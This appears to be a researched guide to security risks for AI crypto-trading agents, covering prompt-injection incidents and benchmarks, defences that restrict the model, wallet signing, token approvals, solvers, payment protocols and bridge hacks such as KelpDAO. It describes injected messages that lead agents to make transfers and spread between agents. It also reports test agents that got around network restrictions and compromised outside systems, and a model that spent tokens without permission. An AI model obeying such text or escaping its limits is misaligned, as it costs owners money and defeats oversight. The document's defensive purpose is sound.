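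The size of the loss is uncertain. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) gives a total of $150,000, while The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) gives at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet and that nobody had confirmed the total. If one wallet did lose that much, either the lower total is wrong or the other 13 lost almost nothing. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

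The cause is even less certain. Yu said the attacker had exploited trust between Grok and Bankr to get unauthorized transactions signed, but he credited this explanation to a reply from Bankr's X account. Bankr's agent also uses that account to answer users, so the explanation may have come from the agent rather than an investigator.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The May 4 attack emptied Grok's own wallet, and it isn't obvious how a reply from Grok could authorize transfers from wallets linked to other accounts. Bankr had also said it now blocked Grok. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of another login, which Bitcoinist took as a hint that the attacker had obtained private keys. Bankr told affected users to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware, either because it suspected stolen keys or, perhaps, as a precaution.

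The Merkle describes the encoded message from May 4 as part of the later 14-wallet breach, so readers could mistake the two incidents for one. The earlier incident is good evidence that one agent's output can trigger another agent's payment. The 14-wallet breach is much weaker evidence of this, and its cause is less well established than the loss to users.

### Trust between agents beyond Bankr

More agents now routinely deal with each other. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which one agent pays another for a service. The payment stays in escrow until a third agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. This protects the buyer from a seller that delivers nothing, but an attacker who fools the evaluating agent can get the money released.

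A hostile message can also spread. Suppose ten agents read the same channel and each compromised agent reposts the message there. If more than one in ten readers obeys it, each compromised agent will compromise more than one other on average, at least at first. Wang and Saxena calculate from published injection rates that such an outbreak could start even among agents running the most resistant leading model in one benchmark.

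### How often injection succeeds

That benchmark, *LivePI* (2026), shows that an attack's success depends heavily on where the text appears. Attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks in a group chat worked on every model tested, which suggests that the agent software gives chat messages too much authority. Owners should be especially cautious about letting an agent follow a traders' group chat.

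The largest set of human attacks comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't.

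*INFUSE* (October 2026) found a higher average of 19.6% across 19 models and 41,824 attack runs. It planted hostile text in places such as files, archives and command output. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time, so an owner shouldn't expect the agent to report an attempted attack.

The best models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But the same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. According to VentureBeat, 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

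Repeated attempts matter because a trading agent may read hundreds of posts a day. *AgentCanary* (2026), another security test, concludes that even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk. If each hostile text has a probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* texts works is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, an agent that reads 200 hostile texts has a 63% chance of obeying at least one, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, the same formula predicts that an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts, but attacks on Opus 4.6 took about 200 to reach that level. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk, but a low rate per attempt still gives too little protection to an agent that trades alone.

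### Training the model or restricting the system

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the model itself. Patlan and colleagues argue for training models to handle other people's money as carefully as a professional would. The competition results support training, since a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. A well-trained model can also notice that a request is strange even if no rule forbids it.

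*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security groups, takes the opposite starting point. It notes that attackers defeated the defenses built into image-recognition models and later those built into language models. It therefore argues that the system should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an unknown program. A program outside the model decides whether each action goes ahead, as with the checking layer for orders.

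The paper builds this approach on three mechanisms, and each has an unsolved problem.

**Separating instructions from data** would prevent an agent from following instructions in a news article, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that separation inside a language model. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop a false price or headline from leading to a bad trade, because the agent uses those as data.

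**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its current task needs, such as read-only permission for an agent that just gives advice. The right permissions are harder to set when the owner's request is vague or changes during the task. A model can translate the request into rules, but it may get them wrong.

**Information flow control** attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where that data may go. A label could keep information about the owner's holdings from reaching an outside website, or prevent text from a stranger's post from supplying the recipient of a transfer. But a model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. Once the agent has read one untrusted post, every order it writes is therefore treated as untrusted. The owner then has to approve many harmless orders or make exceptions to the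 rule.

The paper analyzes 11 known attacks on AI products after the fact and finds uncontrolled information flow in all of them. It doesn't test a complete system that would have stopped them.

Some critics object that capable agents will break out of whatever confines them. In one incident at OpenAI, agents undergoing internal tests used a shared software-download service to get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that the restrictions were incomplete, because the shared service could make outside requests for the agents and let supposedly isolated agents communicate. That is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to build complete restrictions. A trading setup would have a similar gap if the program that reads the news and the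 one that places orders could both edit the same memory.

The two approaches also reduce the agent's usefulness in different ways.

| Defense | Effect on attacks | Lost function |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warnings in the prompt | Success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% in *INFUSE* | Uneven; some setups lost more than others |
| Filters designed for chat safety | About 44% still succeeded on the hardest cases in *INFUSE* | Not stated |
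| Extra training against false memories | Success fell from 85.1% to 1.7% in tests by Patlan and colleagues | None on single-step tasks; longer tasks not tested |
| Removing the tool that sends funds | Blocks transfers made with that tool | The agent can no longer make payments or many blockchain trades |
| A policy enforced outside the model | Blocks every forbidden action, if the check is correct and complete | Legitimate actions outside the policy also fail; *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives no figures |

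The case for outside restrictions is stronger for theft. An owner can list the permitted recipients in advance, and a program can check every address against that list without error. Blockchain transfers are usually irreversible, so even a 0.5% failure rate is hard to accept when a simple check could prevent the loss.

Restrictions outside the model help less when a false story persuades the agent to make a permitted trade. Order limits cap the damage, but only the model or a person can judge whether the story is believable, so the owner also needs a model that resists such deception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts combining the two, provided that the final permission never depends on the model alone.

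### Separating the reader from the trader

A practical setup uses two agents. The first reads news and posts but has no wallet, exchange credential or order tool. It fills in a short form with fixed fields, such as the asset, event type, source and time. A program rejects any form with an unexpected value and passes the rest to the second agent, which can request orders but never sees the original text. The form can still contain a false claim, so the program should also require confirmation from a second, independent source before the agent trades on major news. Two websites that copied the same press release count as one source.

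Under this arrangement, the trading agent may miss a subtle point in an announcement or get a worse price while waiting for confirmation. An owner who trades once a week will hardly notice, but a strategy that depends on reacting to news within seconds may stop working.

An agent's memory should record who supplied each item and when, and text from strangers shouldn't enter the memory the trading agent uses. Patlan and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of stored context before an agent relies on it. Recipient addresses and spending permissions belong in the locked policy, where a false memory can't change them. If several people use the same agent, each should have a separate memory.

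Messages from other agents should go through the reader too, even if they come from a well-known company's model. The agent should obey a command only if it arrives through a channel that the owner alone can use, such as a login to the agent's app. It shouldn't treat a public post as a command, even from the owner's account, because an agent may be running that account and repeating what strangers tell it.

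The owner can test all three routes with a wallet on a test network by planting a request for a tiny transfer in a news item, a saved memory and another agent's message. The owner should then start a new session and make an ordinary request, since a planted memory may have no effect until then. If the agent asks for the transfer but the policy check blocks it, the check works and the model needs improvement. If the transfer goes through, the agent isn't ready to handle real money.

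## Signing wallet transactions and using third parties to execute them

With an ordinary wallet, the last good chance to stop a bad transfer is before the wallet signs it. After that, anyone who has the signed transaction can send it to the network without asking the owner.

### What a signature authorizes

A signed Ethereum transaction does not expire. It carries a sequence number that works only once, so the owner can cancel a pending transaction only by getting another one with the same number onto the blockchain first, often within a few seconds.

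Wallets also sign messages that a smart contract will later accept as proof of permission. Signing one costs nothing and moves no money, so it can look harmless. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a coffee subscription for 25 USDC. The wallet signs a "permit" with the right merchant, the right amount and a Friday deadline. But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once the permit is on the blockchain, the merchant, or a thief with the merchant's key, can send the 25 USDC to any address, even months later.

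The paper therefore judges a signature by everything it makes possible:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(\sigma) \subseteq \mathcal{M}$$

Here *σ* is the signed object, Auth(*σ*) is the set of transfer sequences that anyone holding it could cause, and *M* is the set of sequences the owner approved. You et al. prove that a signed payment can meet this standard only if it fixes the recipients, caps the total and stops working by the owner's deadline. The coffee permit doesn't fix the recipient or limit when the money can move, so no choice of amount or date would make it safe.

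The researchers then generated 2,130 signed objects and ran almost 63,000 test programs against local copies of the contracts. Of the 1,680 objects that allowed a forbidden transfer, 265 passed both a check of the displayed details and an address allowlist. The team's checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. A separate automated tester found no forbidden transfer among the accepted objects. The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, and they chose the mix of faults, so the results don't show how often real wallets sign something dangerous.

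### Who holds the key

Most crypto MCP servers work only if the owner gives them a private key, according to the Google Cloud guide *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, 2025). Giving the server a key is one of four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could steal the money | Who can stop a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the private key | Anyone who copies the key or takes control of the agent | Only the agent's own software, before it signs |
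| A hosting company holds the key | A dishonest employee, someone who breaks into the company, or someone who misleads the agent | The company |
| A signing service applies the owner's rules | Someone who misleads the agent, within the rules, or someone who takes over the owner's login | The service, by refusing to sign |
| A smart-contract account gives the agent a limited, temporary key | Someone who gets that key, within its limits, or someone who gets the owner's main key or finds a flaw in the contract | The contract, automatically, or the owner, by canceling the temporary key in time |

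**The agent holds the key.** Owockibot, an AI agent that held its own keys, lost about $2,100 in February 2026 after the keys leaked. An owner may have no time to react to a leak. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* describes programs that watch Bitcoin wallets with exposed keys and compete to take any new deposit immediately. Money sent to an exposed wallet to pay for a rescue could be taken the same way. Delaroche recommends giving an agent a key only for tests.

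**A hosting company holds the wallet's key.** The owner sends a prepaid balance to the wallet, and the agent can spend until the balance runs out. The company can refuse transfers, as Bankr did after a breach of 14 wallets, but a single break-in at the company could expose many customers. The owner should keep the balance small, because that is the only limit that doesn't depend on the company.

**A signing service can apply rules set by the owner.** Circle, the company behind USDC, offers agent wallets whose key exists as two shares. Signing requires both, so Circle can't move the money alone, and the agent never sees either share. The owner can set daily or monthly USDC limits, list permitted recipients and block particular contracts. Circle says the spending limits cover outgoing transfers and x402 payments, so the owner of a trading agent should test whether they also cover swaps. The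 owner should also make sure the agent's login can't change the rules.

**A smart-contract account limits the agent's key.** The owner keeps the main key, the agent has a separate one, and the account's code checks each request the agent makes. For payments, You et al. recommend limiting the amount, recipient and time, and allowing only the plain transfer function. If the agent can also grant spending approvals, it could give one to the permitted recipient, who could then send the money anywhere. A key that can spend $100 a day for a week can spend $700 in total. A trading key instead needs permission to call named swap contracts, with the proceeds returning to the same account.

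The owner can also keep the only key and have the agent draft transactions, which Delaroche considers safer for most people. If the agent must sign alone, the limits need to hold even when no attacker is involved. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its models had spent test tokens without permission.

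### Unlimited token approvals

A wallet usually has to approve a swap contract before the contract can take a token such as USDC from it. The approval names the contract and the largest amount it may take.

Suppose a wallet holds 5,000 USDC and an agent is about to swap 100 of it. To avoid paying for a new approval each time, the agent approves the swap contract to spend an unlimited amount of USDC. The swap takes 100 USDC, but the contract can still take the other 4,900. If the owner deposits another 10,000 USDC next month, the contract can take 14,900. The approval doesn't expose the wallet's other tokens, because each approval covers only one token.

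If the agent had approved exactly 100 USDC, nothing would be exposed after the swap, because the token's contract subtracts each withdrawal from the approved amount. But many token contracts treat an approval for the highest possible number as unlimited and never reduce it.

Unlimited approvals were already common before AI agents. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that they made up 60% of approval transactions on Ethereum and that about 2.9 million of 4.9 million users had granted at least one unlimited approval. Even a contract written in good faith can put approved tokens at risk, because an attacker may find a flaw in it or its administrator may be able to replace its code.

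A misplaced decimal can also do more damage in an approval than in a transfer. If the agent tries to transfer a million times too much, the transaction fails because the wallet doesn't have the money. An approval for the same amount succeeds and exposes the whole balance.

Even an approval for the exact amount fails the standard of You et al., because the approved contract can choose the recipient and the approval doesn't expire. That standard is meant for payments to a known recipient. A trading agent that refused every approval couldn't use many swap contracts, so the practical aim is to keep approvals small and brief. A smart-contract account can approve the exact amount, make the swap and reset any remainder to zero in one transaction that either completes or fails as a whole. The owner can cancel an old approval with another transaction, but this doesn't recover money already taken.

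### Checks before signing

Suppose the agent wants to swap 500 USDC for ether at $2,500, which should buy about 0.2 ether. A program outside the model should make these checks before it allows the wallet to sign:

1. **Decode the call.** The program translates the raw data into a contract, a function and its inputs. It has to use the exact data the wallet will sign. In the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the screen displayed one transaction while the signers approved another.
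2. **Simulate it.** The program runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain in its current state.
3. **Compare the result with the intent.** 500 USDC should leave, about 0.2 ether should arrive, and no other balance should change except for the network fee. The program also has to look for leftover approvals, which don't show up as balance changes.
4. **Check the recipient.** The program compares the whole address with a locked list, because scammers create addresses that share the first and last characters of a real one.
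5. **Set a minimum amount to receive.** With a 1% tolerance, the minimum is 0.198 ether. If the swap would deliver less, the contract cancels it, although the wallet may still pay a network fee.

The program should calculate the minimum itself, using a price from an independent source. A misled agent might set it to zero.

### Changes after the simulation

A simulation reflects the state of the blockchain only when it runs. Before the transaction executes, another trader may move the price, a contract's administrator may replace its code, or a token's owner may raise its transfer fee. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) calls these changes state drift and proposes a wallet contract that checks the final result as part of the transaction. If the balances, payments or approvals end up outside set limits, the contract undoes the whole transaction.

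Ghosh tested this on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios in a simulated market.

| Defense | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation with loss limits | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| The same, plus conditions the wallet enforces during execution | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, something changed after the check. Simulation alone stopped none of these attacks and the allowlist stopped 10, while the enforced conditions kept the attacker from gaining anything in all 50. In some scenarios, a token's transfer fee rose just before a payment, so the wallet sent the expected amount but the recipient got as little as 10% of it. The wallet therefore has to check what the recipient receives as well as its own balance.

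The full system failed in nine scenarios, all of which used a series of swaps that each lost about 1.8%. Each swap was within the limits, but a $5,000 loss budget for the session kept the attacker's total gain below $4,800. These settings are too loose for a small account, because the loss limit for each transaction was 3% of its value plus $25, which would allow a $40 loss (8%) on a $500 swap.

Adding a second language model as a reviewer can backfire. In one attack, the administrator of a swap contract replaced the contract's code after the check. Claude Opus 5.5 approved the swap in two of five cases when it saw only the decoded call, but in all five when it also saw a simulation that showed no problems. The mistake is understandable because the simulation was accurate when the model read it. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

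The extra checks added about 41,000 gas (Ethereum's unit of computing work), which would cost about $1 with ether at $2,500 and moderate network fees. The checks can also block legitimate transactions. For example, a transfer to a genuine bridge looks like a loss because nothing comes back immediately, so the owner has to allow it explicitly.

Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, and the simulated market was much simpler than a real one. The system doesn't cover signed messages such as permits, which need a separate check like Closure.

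### Routing services and solvers

Many blockchain swaps use liquidity pools, which are smart contracts that hold two tokens and set a price from the ratio between them. An order that is large relative to its pool moves the price against the buyer, which is called price impact. A routing service looks for a better path, perhaps through several pools, and prepares a transaction for the swap. The agent's wallet signs that transaction, so the checks above apply directly.

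Other services use solvers, which are competing firms or programs that fill orders for users. The wallet signs an order that states what to sell, the minimum to receive and an expiry time. Solvers bid in an auction, and the winner chooses the route and submits the transaction. The service's contract enforces the signed minimum. But the signature doesn't oblige any solver to fill the order or find the best price, so the owner depends on competition among solvers to get more than the minimum.

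Other traders may also see the order before it executes, because pending transactions usually wait in a public queue called the mempool. Algithami explains that people can profit by placing their own transactions before or after the pending ones.

In a sandwich attack, someone trades just before and just after another trader's order to profit from the price change it causes. Suppose an agent is buying $50,000 of ether at $2,500 and expects 20 ether. The attacker buys first, which pushes the agent's average price up to $2,600, then sells after the agent's order has raised the price further. The agent gets about 19.2 ether and loses about $1,900. If the agent had set a minimum of 19.8 ether, the purchase would have been canceled.

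Attackers can also read the minimum an order will accept, so the tolerance is roughly the most they can take. In Ghosh's tests, an attacker who knew the tolerance was 1% found no profitable trade, partly because they would have had to pay the pool's 0.3% fee twice. A tighter tolerance leaves less for attackers but causes more orders to fail when prices move normally. The owner can also send orders privately to avoid the public queue, but then has to trust the service that receives them.

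### How a $50 million swap returned $36,000

On March 12, 2026, someone used the website of the lending protocol Aave to swap $50.4 million of a token representing deposited USDT, a dollar stablecoin, for a token representing deposited AAVE, the protocol's own currency. They received about $36,000 worth. CoW Swap, which uses solvers, handled the order.

The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reconstructs the swap from both organizations' reports. The best initial quotes offered $5 million to $6 million worth of AAVE, but they failed verification because of an outdated technical limit in CoW Swap's software. The only quote that passed offered about 329 AAVE, and the system used it to set the order's minimum. During execution, one solver found a better route and won two auctions but never got a transaction onto the blockchain. It then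 stopped bidding, and a weaker solver filled the order through a pool that held about $73,000.

The order still satisfied its signed terms. According to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson*, Aave engineer Martin Grabina said the slippage tolerance was 1.21% and the user received 0.7% more than the terms required. The low tolerance didn't protect the user because it was measured from a terrible quote. If the minimum had been set 5% below an independent market price, the order would have required almost $48 million worth of AAVE. Apparently no solver could have filled it, so the user would have kept their money.

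Aave blamed the lack of liquidity, which explains most of the loss, since the trade would have lost about $45 million even at the best initial quotes. CoW Swap acknowledged several failures in its own system, which may account for most of the rest.

CoW Swap also found signs that the order had leaked from a private channel into the public queue. According to reports based on Arkham Intelligence data, a company that assembles Ethereum blocks gained about $34 million and a trading bot gained about $9.9 million. CoW Swap was still investigating the suspected leak, so it isn't clear how much of these gains depended on it.

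Aave's website had warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user ticked a box on a mobile device to accept it. An agent that sends orders through an API might never receive such a warning. Aave now blocks swaps with more than 25% price impact unless the user turns off the protection. That still allows a loss of up to $125 on a $500 swap, so an agent's own limit should be much tighter.

### What payment standards prove

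Agents also sign payments for market data and other services, and several new standards define how. One of these standards, x402, is already widely used. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu et al., 2026) reports more than 75 million x402 transactions in one 30-day period.

Under x402, the seller requests an amount and gives an address, and the agent's wallet signs the payment. A service called a facilitator may check the payment and submit it, but Cloudflare notes that the facilitator doesn't hold the money. The signature proves that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, but not that the address belongs to the intended seller or that the wallet's owner wanted the purchase.

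The facilitator's check can't reliably catch unauthorized payments if the seller supplies the terms it checks against. You et al. ran x402's checks on 780 unauthorized payments. 120 passed when the terms were based on the owner's limits, and 690 passed when the seller wrote the terms. The wallet should therefore compare each payment with the limits the owner approved.

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, records more about the owner's approval. If the owner is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they approve limits beforehand, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. In both cases, the approval of the specific purchase includes a digital fingerprint of the seller's offer, so nobody can reuse that approval for a different offer. The limits contain no such fingerprint because the owner sets them before the seller makes an offer. They can cover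 several purchases if the owner allows it.

These records can prove that a purchase was within the approved limits, but not that the agent chose well. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false product listing or tool result can mislead the agent before it signs. The paper identifies 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one setup. The researchers demonstrated those eight on a system they built, because they found no complete public deployment to test.

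A series of valid steps can also lead to a result the owner never approved. Jiang and colleagues examined x402, AP2, the Machine Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and found 40 previously undocumented gaps in how these standards connect approval, payment and delivery. The findings come mainly from mathematical models of the standards, though they confirmed ten with working code or other technical checks.

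If an agent retries a payment with a new code, the seller may be able to collect twice. The wallet should count both authorizations toward the spending cap until one expires or the owner cancels it.

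## Moving funds across a bridge

A swap on one blockchain can succeed or fail as a whole, so a wallet can check the final result and cancel the swap if that result is wrong. A bridge transfer lacks this protection because it needs separate transactions on two blockchains and depends on other parties to act between them.

### From locking to release

Suppose the agent moves 0.2 ether, worth $500, from Ethereum to another blockchain. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges*, describe the typical workflow, which here would run as follows:

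1. **Lock.** The agent's wallet sends the ether to the bridge's contract on Ethereum. The contract keeps it and records a numbered message with the amount, recipient and destination.
2. **Wait.** Programs outside both blockchains notice the message and wait until the network is unlikely to reverse the block that contains it.
3. **Deliver.** They submit the message to the bridge's contract on the second blockchain, along with signatures or a proof.
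4. **Verify.** That contract checks the evidence and the sender, and makes sure it hasn't already accepted the same message.
5. **Create.** The contract creates 0.2 of a token that represents ether and sends it to the agent's wallet.

To move the funds back, the bridge destroys the copy, repeats the checks in the other direction and releases the original ether. This design is called lock-and-mint. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of bridge attacks, describes two alternatives. Some bridges destroy the token on the first blockchain and create it again on the second, as Circle does with USDC. Others pay the recipient from money they already hold on the second blockchain.

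A lock-and-mint bridge must hold at least as many originals as there are copies. If an attacker gets it to release originals without destroying any copies, the remaining copies lose their backing. The agent is therefore exposed to the bridge's risk for as long as it holds a copy, not just during the few minutes of the transfer.

### What counts as evidence

The second blockchain can't read the first, so the contract there needs evidence that the deposit happened. Bridges differ in what they accept.

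| Method | What the contract requires | How a false message can pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | Approval from one organization | An attacker controls or deceives that organization | KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026 |
| Several verifiers | Enough approvals from a fixed list | An attacker controls or deceives enough of them | Wormhole |
| Proof of the other blockchain's state | Proof that the message is in a block the first network accepted | The code that checks the proof has a flaw | Rainbow Bridge, zkBridge |
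| Challenge period | No successful objection before a deadline | Nobody objects in time, or the code mishandles the objection | Nomad |

A contract that checks a proof doesn't rely on anyone's report of the deposit, but proof-based bridges can still fail. In April 2026, an attacker used forged proofs to take control of a token at Hyperbridge and create a billion copies of DOT, the currency of the Polkadot network. The loss was only about $237,000, according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026).

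A bridge's cryptography is seldom its weak point. Wang and colleagues found 1,482 verification flaws in 588 audit reports on 36 bridges, and only 45 involved signature checks or cryptographic code. Nearly half were failures to reject malformed or unsupported messages. These counts don't show what causes thefts, though, because auditors report flaws so that developers can fix them.

Ahmadvand and colleagues cataloged 72 bridge attacks from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. Since 2023, 88% of the losses have come from how people set up or ran bridges, for example with too few verifiers or poorly protected keys. Code bugs still caused 15 of the 22 incidents in the first seven months of 2026, but those incidents were mostly much smaller.

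### The odds with one, two or three verifiers

Suppose each verifier has a 2% chance of compromise over some period, and that one verifier's compromise doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that an attacker can get a false message approved is then:

- **One verifier:** 2%.
- **Two that must agree:** 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%.
- **Any two out of three:** 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

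The last calculation adds the probability that exactly two verifiers fail, which can happen in three ways, to the probability that all three fail. A bridge that needs two out of three verifiers to agree is about three times as risky as one that needs both of its two verifiers, but it causes fewer delays. If each verifier is offline 2% of the time, the two-out-of-three bridge stops about 0.12% of the time, compared with about 4% for the two-verifier bridge.

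All of this depends on the verifiers being independent. Suppose two verifiers learn about the first blockchain from the same data provider, and that there is a 1% chance of someone corrupting that provider. Each verifier also has a 1.01% chance of failing for its own reasons, so its total risk is still 2%. The chance that both approve a false message is now

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0101^2 \approx 0.0101$$

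or about 1%, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Even ten verifiers that all had to agree would fail about 1% of the time if they all used that provider.

Ahmadvand and colleagues check whether verifiers share an organization, an infrastructure account, a data provider or the software that reads the first blockchain. Verifiers with separate blockchain addresses can still share any of these. At the bridge Multichain, one party controlled the whole signing system and could move the funds alone.

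### The KelpDAO exploit

On April 18, 2026, an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a bridge that relied on one verifier. No AI agent caused the theft. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a North Korean hacking group, based partly on investigations by the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike.

KelpDAO, or Kelp, issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have staked (committed to help secure blockchain networks in return for payments). Kelp's bridge locked rsETH on Ethereum and created copies on other networks. It used LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose its own verifiers. For messages from the Unichain blockchain to Ethereum, the bridge required only one verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

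The Defiant's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* reports Kelp's claim, based on public data, that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts had a single-verifier minimum. Kelp and LayerZero disagree about who was responsible for the setting.

The attack began on March 6, when the hackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code. They used the developer's login sessions to enter the company's cloud systems, where they tampered with two nodes, the servers that provide data on a blockchain's current state. On April 18, they flooded outside data providers with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two corrupted nodes. LayerZero puts the start of the flood at 16:30 UTC in this report, but at 17:20 in its earlier *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026).

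The nodes then falsely reported that someone on Unichain had sent 116,500 rsETH back to Ethereum, and the verifier approved the message. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), Ethereum accepted message number 308 on that route when Unichain had sent only 307. The verifier had signed the forged message with its own keys, which the hackers hadn't stolen. The message also named the right sender and carried the next number in the sequence, so it passed every check on Ethereum.

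As an internal safeguard, the verifier required two of its three signers to approve each message. Hypernative found that two of them signed the forged message. Because both had received false data, the second signature added no protection.

At 17:35 UTC, the bridge released 116,500 rsETH. According to Aave, the bridge's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. Hypernative puts the starting balance at 156,874 rsETH and the loss at 74% of it, but that balance is exactly the stolen amount plus the 40,374 rsETH that the bridge held later. Aave's figures, taken one block before the theft and immediately after it, seem more reliable.

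Kelp paused its main contracts at 18:21, 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). At 18:26 and 18:28, the attacker tried and failed to take another 40,000 rsETH. The Block attributes the failures to the pause, while Aave's report attributes them to Kelp's freeze of the receiving address. *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), an unsigned timeline, supports Aave's explanation and dates the freeze to 18:23. By then, the attacker had already used stolen rsETH to borrow at Aave, which later led to losses and frozen withdrawals there.

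A limit on withdrawals could have kept the theft small even though the verifier had failed. Ahmadvand and colleagues give this bound:

$$\text{loss} \le \min\{V,\; C_0 + r\Delta\}$$

Here *V* is the value at risk, *C*₀ is the amount the bridge can release at once, *r* is the rate at which that allowance refills, and Δ is the time it takes to stop the bridge. If the allowance is $1 million and refills at $1 million a day, and the bridge is stopped after one hour, an attacker could take at most about $1.04 million. The limit has to cover every way of releasing funds, and the attacker must not be able to remove it. The limit also makes honest customers wait to move large amounts.

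Kelp's bridge had no such limit. Hypernative calculates that the stolen amount was 327 times the largest previous transfer into the Ethereum contract and more than 2,300 times all the rsETH on Unichain, about 49 tokens.

### What an agent could have seen beforehand

An agent that checked the bridge before April 18 could have seen that one verifier was enough to approve a message from Unichain, because the setting was public on Ethereum. It could also have seen that transfers had no size limit and that a single-key account controlled the verifier settings.

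An agent could not have seen the break-in. According to LayerZero's earlier statement, the corrupted nodes gave false answers only to the verifier and correct answers to everyone else, so an agent that compared several data sources would have found that they all agreed.

The agent also could not have judged the risk by checking only its own route, because all the copies of rsETH, on more than a dozen networks, depended on the same locked tokens. For example, rsETH that an agent had moved to Arbitrum could lose its backing through the route from Unichain, even if the agent had never used Unichain. Two days after the theft, the bridge held 40,373 rsETH against 152,577 in copies, enough to back about 26% of them.

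Having a single verifier is a good reason to avoid a bridge, but it doesn't reliably predict which bridge will fail next. Many LayerZero applications used a single verifier on the day of the theft, and LayerZero found no others affected. In the study by Ahmadvand and colleagues, public blockchain data showed the weakness in advance in 21 of the 29 attacks caused by a bridge's setup. The other eight involved things like message-relaying software or a hijacked website, which a blockchain doesn't record. The study also had no comparison group of bridges that were never attacked.

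After the theft, the shortage of locked tokens was visible from 17:35, more than two and a half hours before Kelp's first public statement at 20:10. An agent that compared the number of locked tokens with the number of copies just before each transfer could have stopped in time to avoid adding to its losses, although it would have had to count the copies on every network.

### Before the agent sends anything

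Anyone can create a token called "ETH" or "USDC", and two bridges may create different copies of the same asset. The agent should take the token's contract address on the destination blockchain from the issuer's documentation and check that the bridge will deliver that exact token. A program should compare the full addresses. In 2021, an attacker exploited THORChain's bridge software, which identified a token by its symbol.

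An agent should read the verifier settings on the blockchain that will receive the message, because the contract there decides whether to accept it. For a round trip, the agent has to check the settings for both directions. Ahmadvand and colleagues provide a scoring system with useful thresholds, though they acknowledge that the exact cutoffs are a matter of judgment.

| Setting | Weak | Strong |
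|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | One, or no more than half of the verifiers | At least two thirds, with no way around them |
| Independence | Most verifiers share two or more of the four dependencies above | Verifiers differ in all four |
| Delay before a code change | None | At least 48 hours |
| Withdrawal limit | None, or as large as the whole reserve | At most 5% of the reserve per day |
| Emergency stop | None | Several people can trigger it, and it works if one is unavailable |

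The agent should read these settings again before each transfer, because they can change. According to LayerZero, Kelp's bridge had once required two verifiers. In four of the seven attacks with known timing, the theft came within an hour of a change to the bridge's code or controls, so a weekly check would probably have missed the change.

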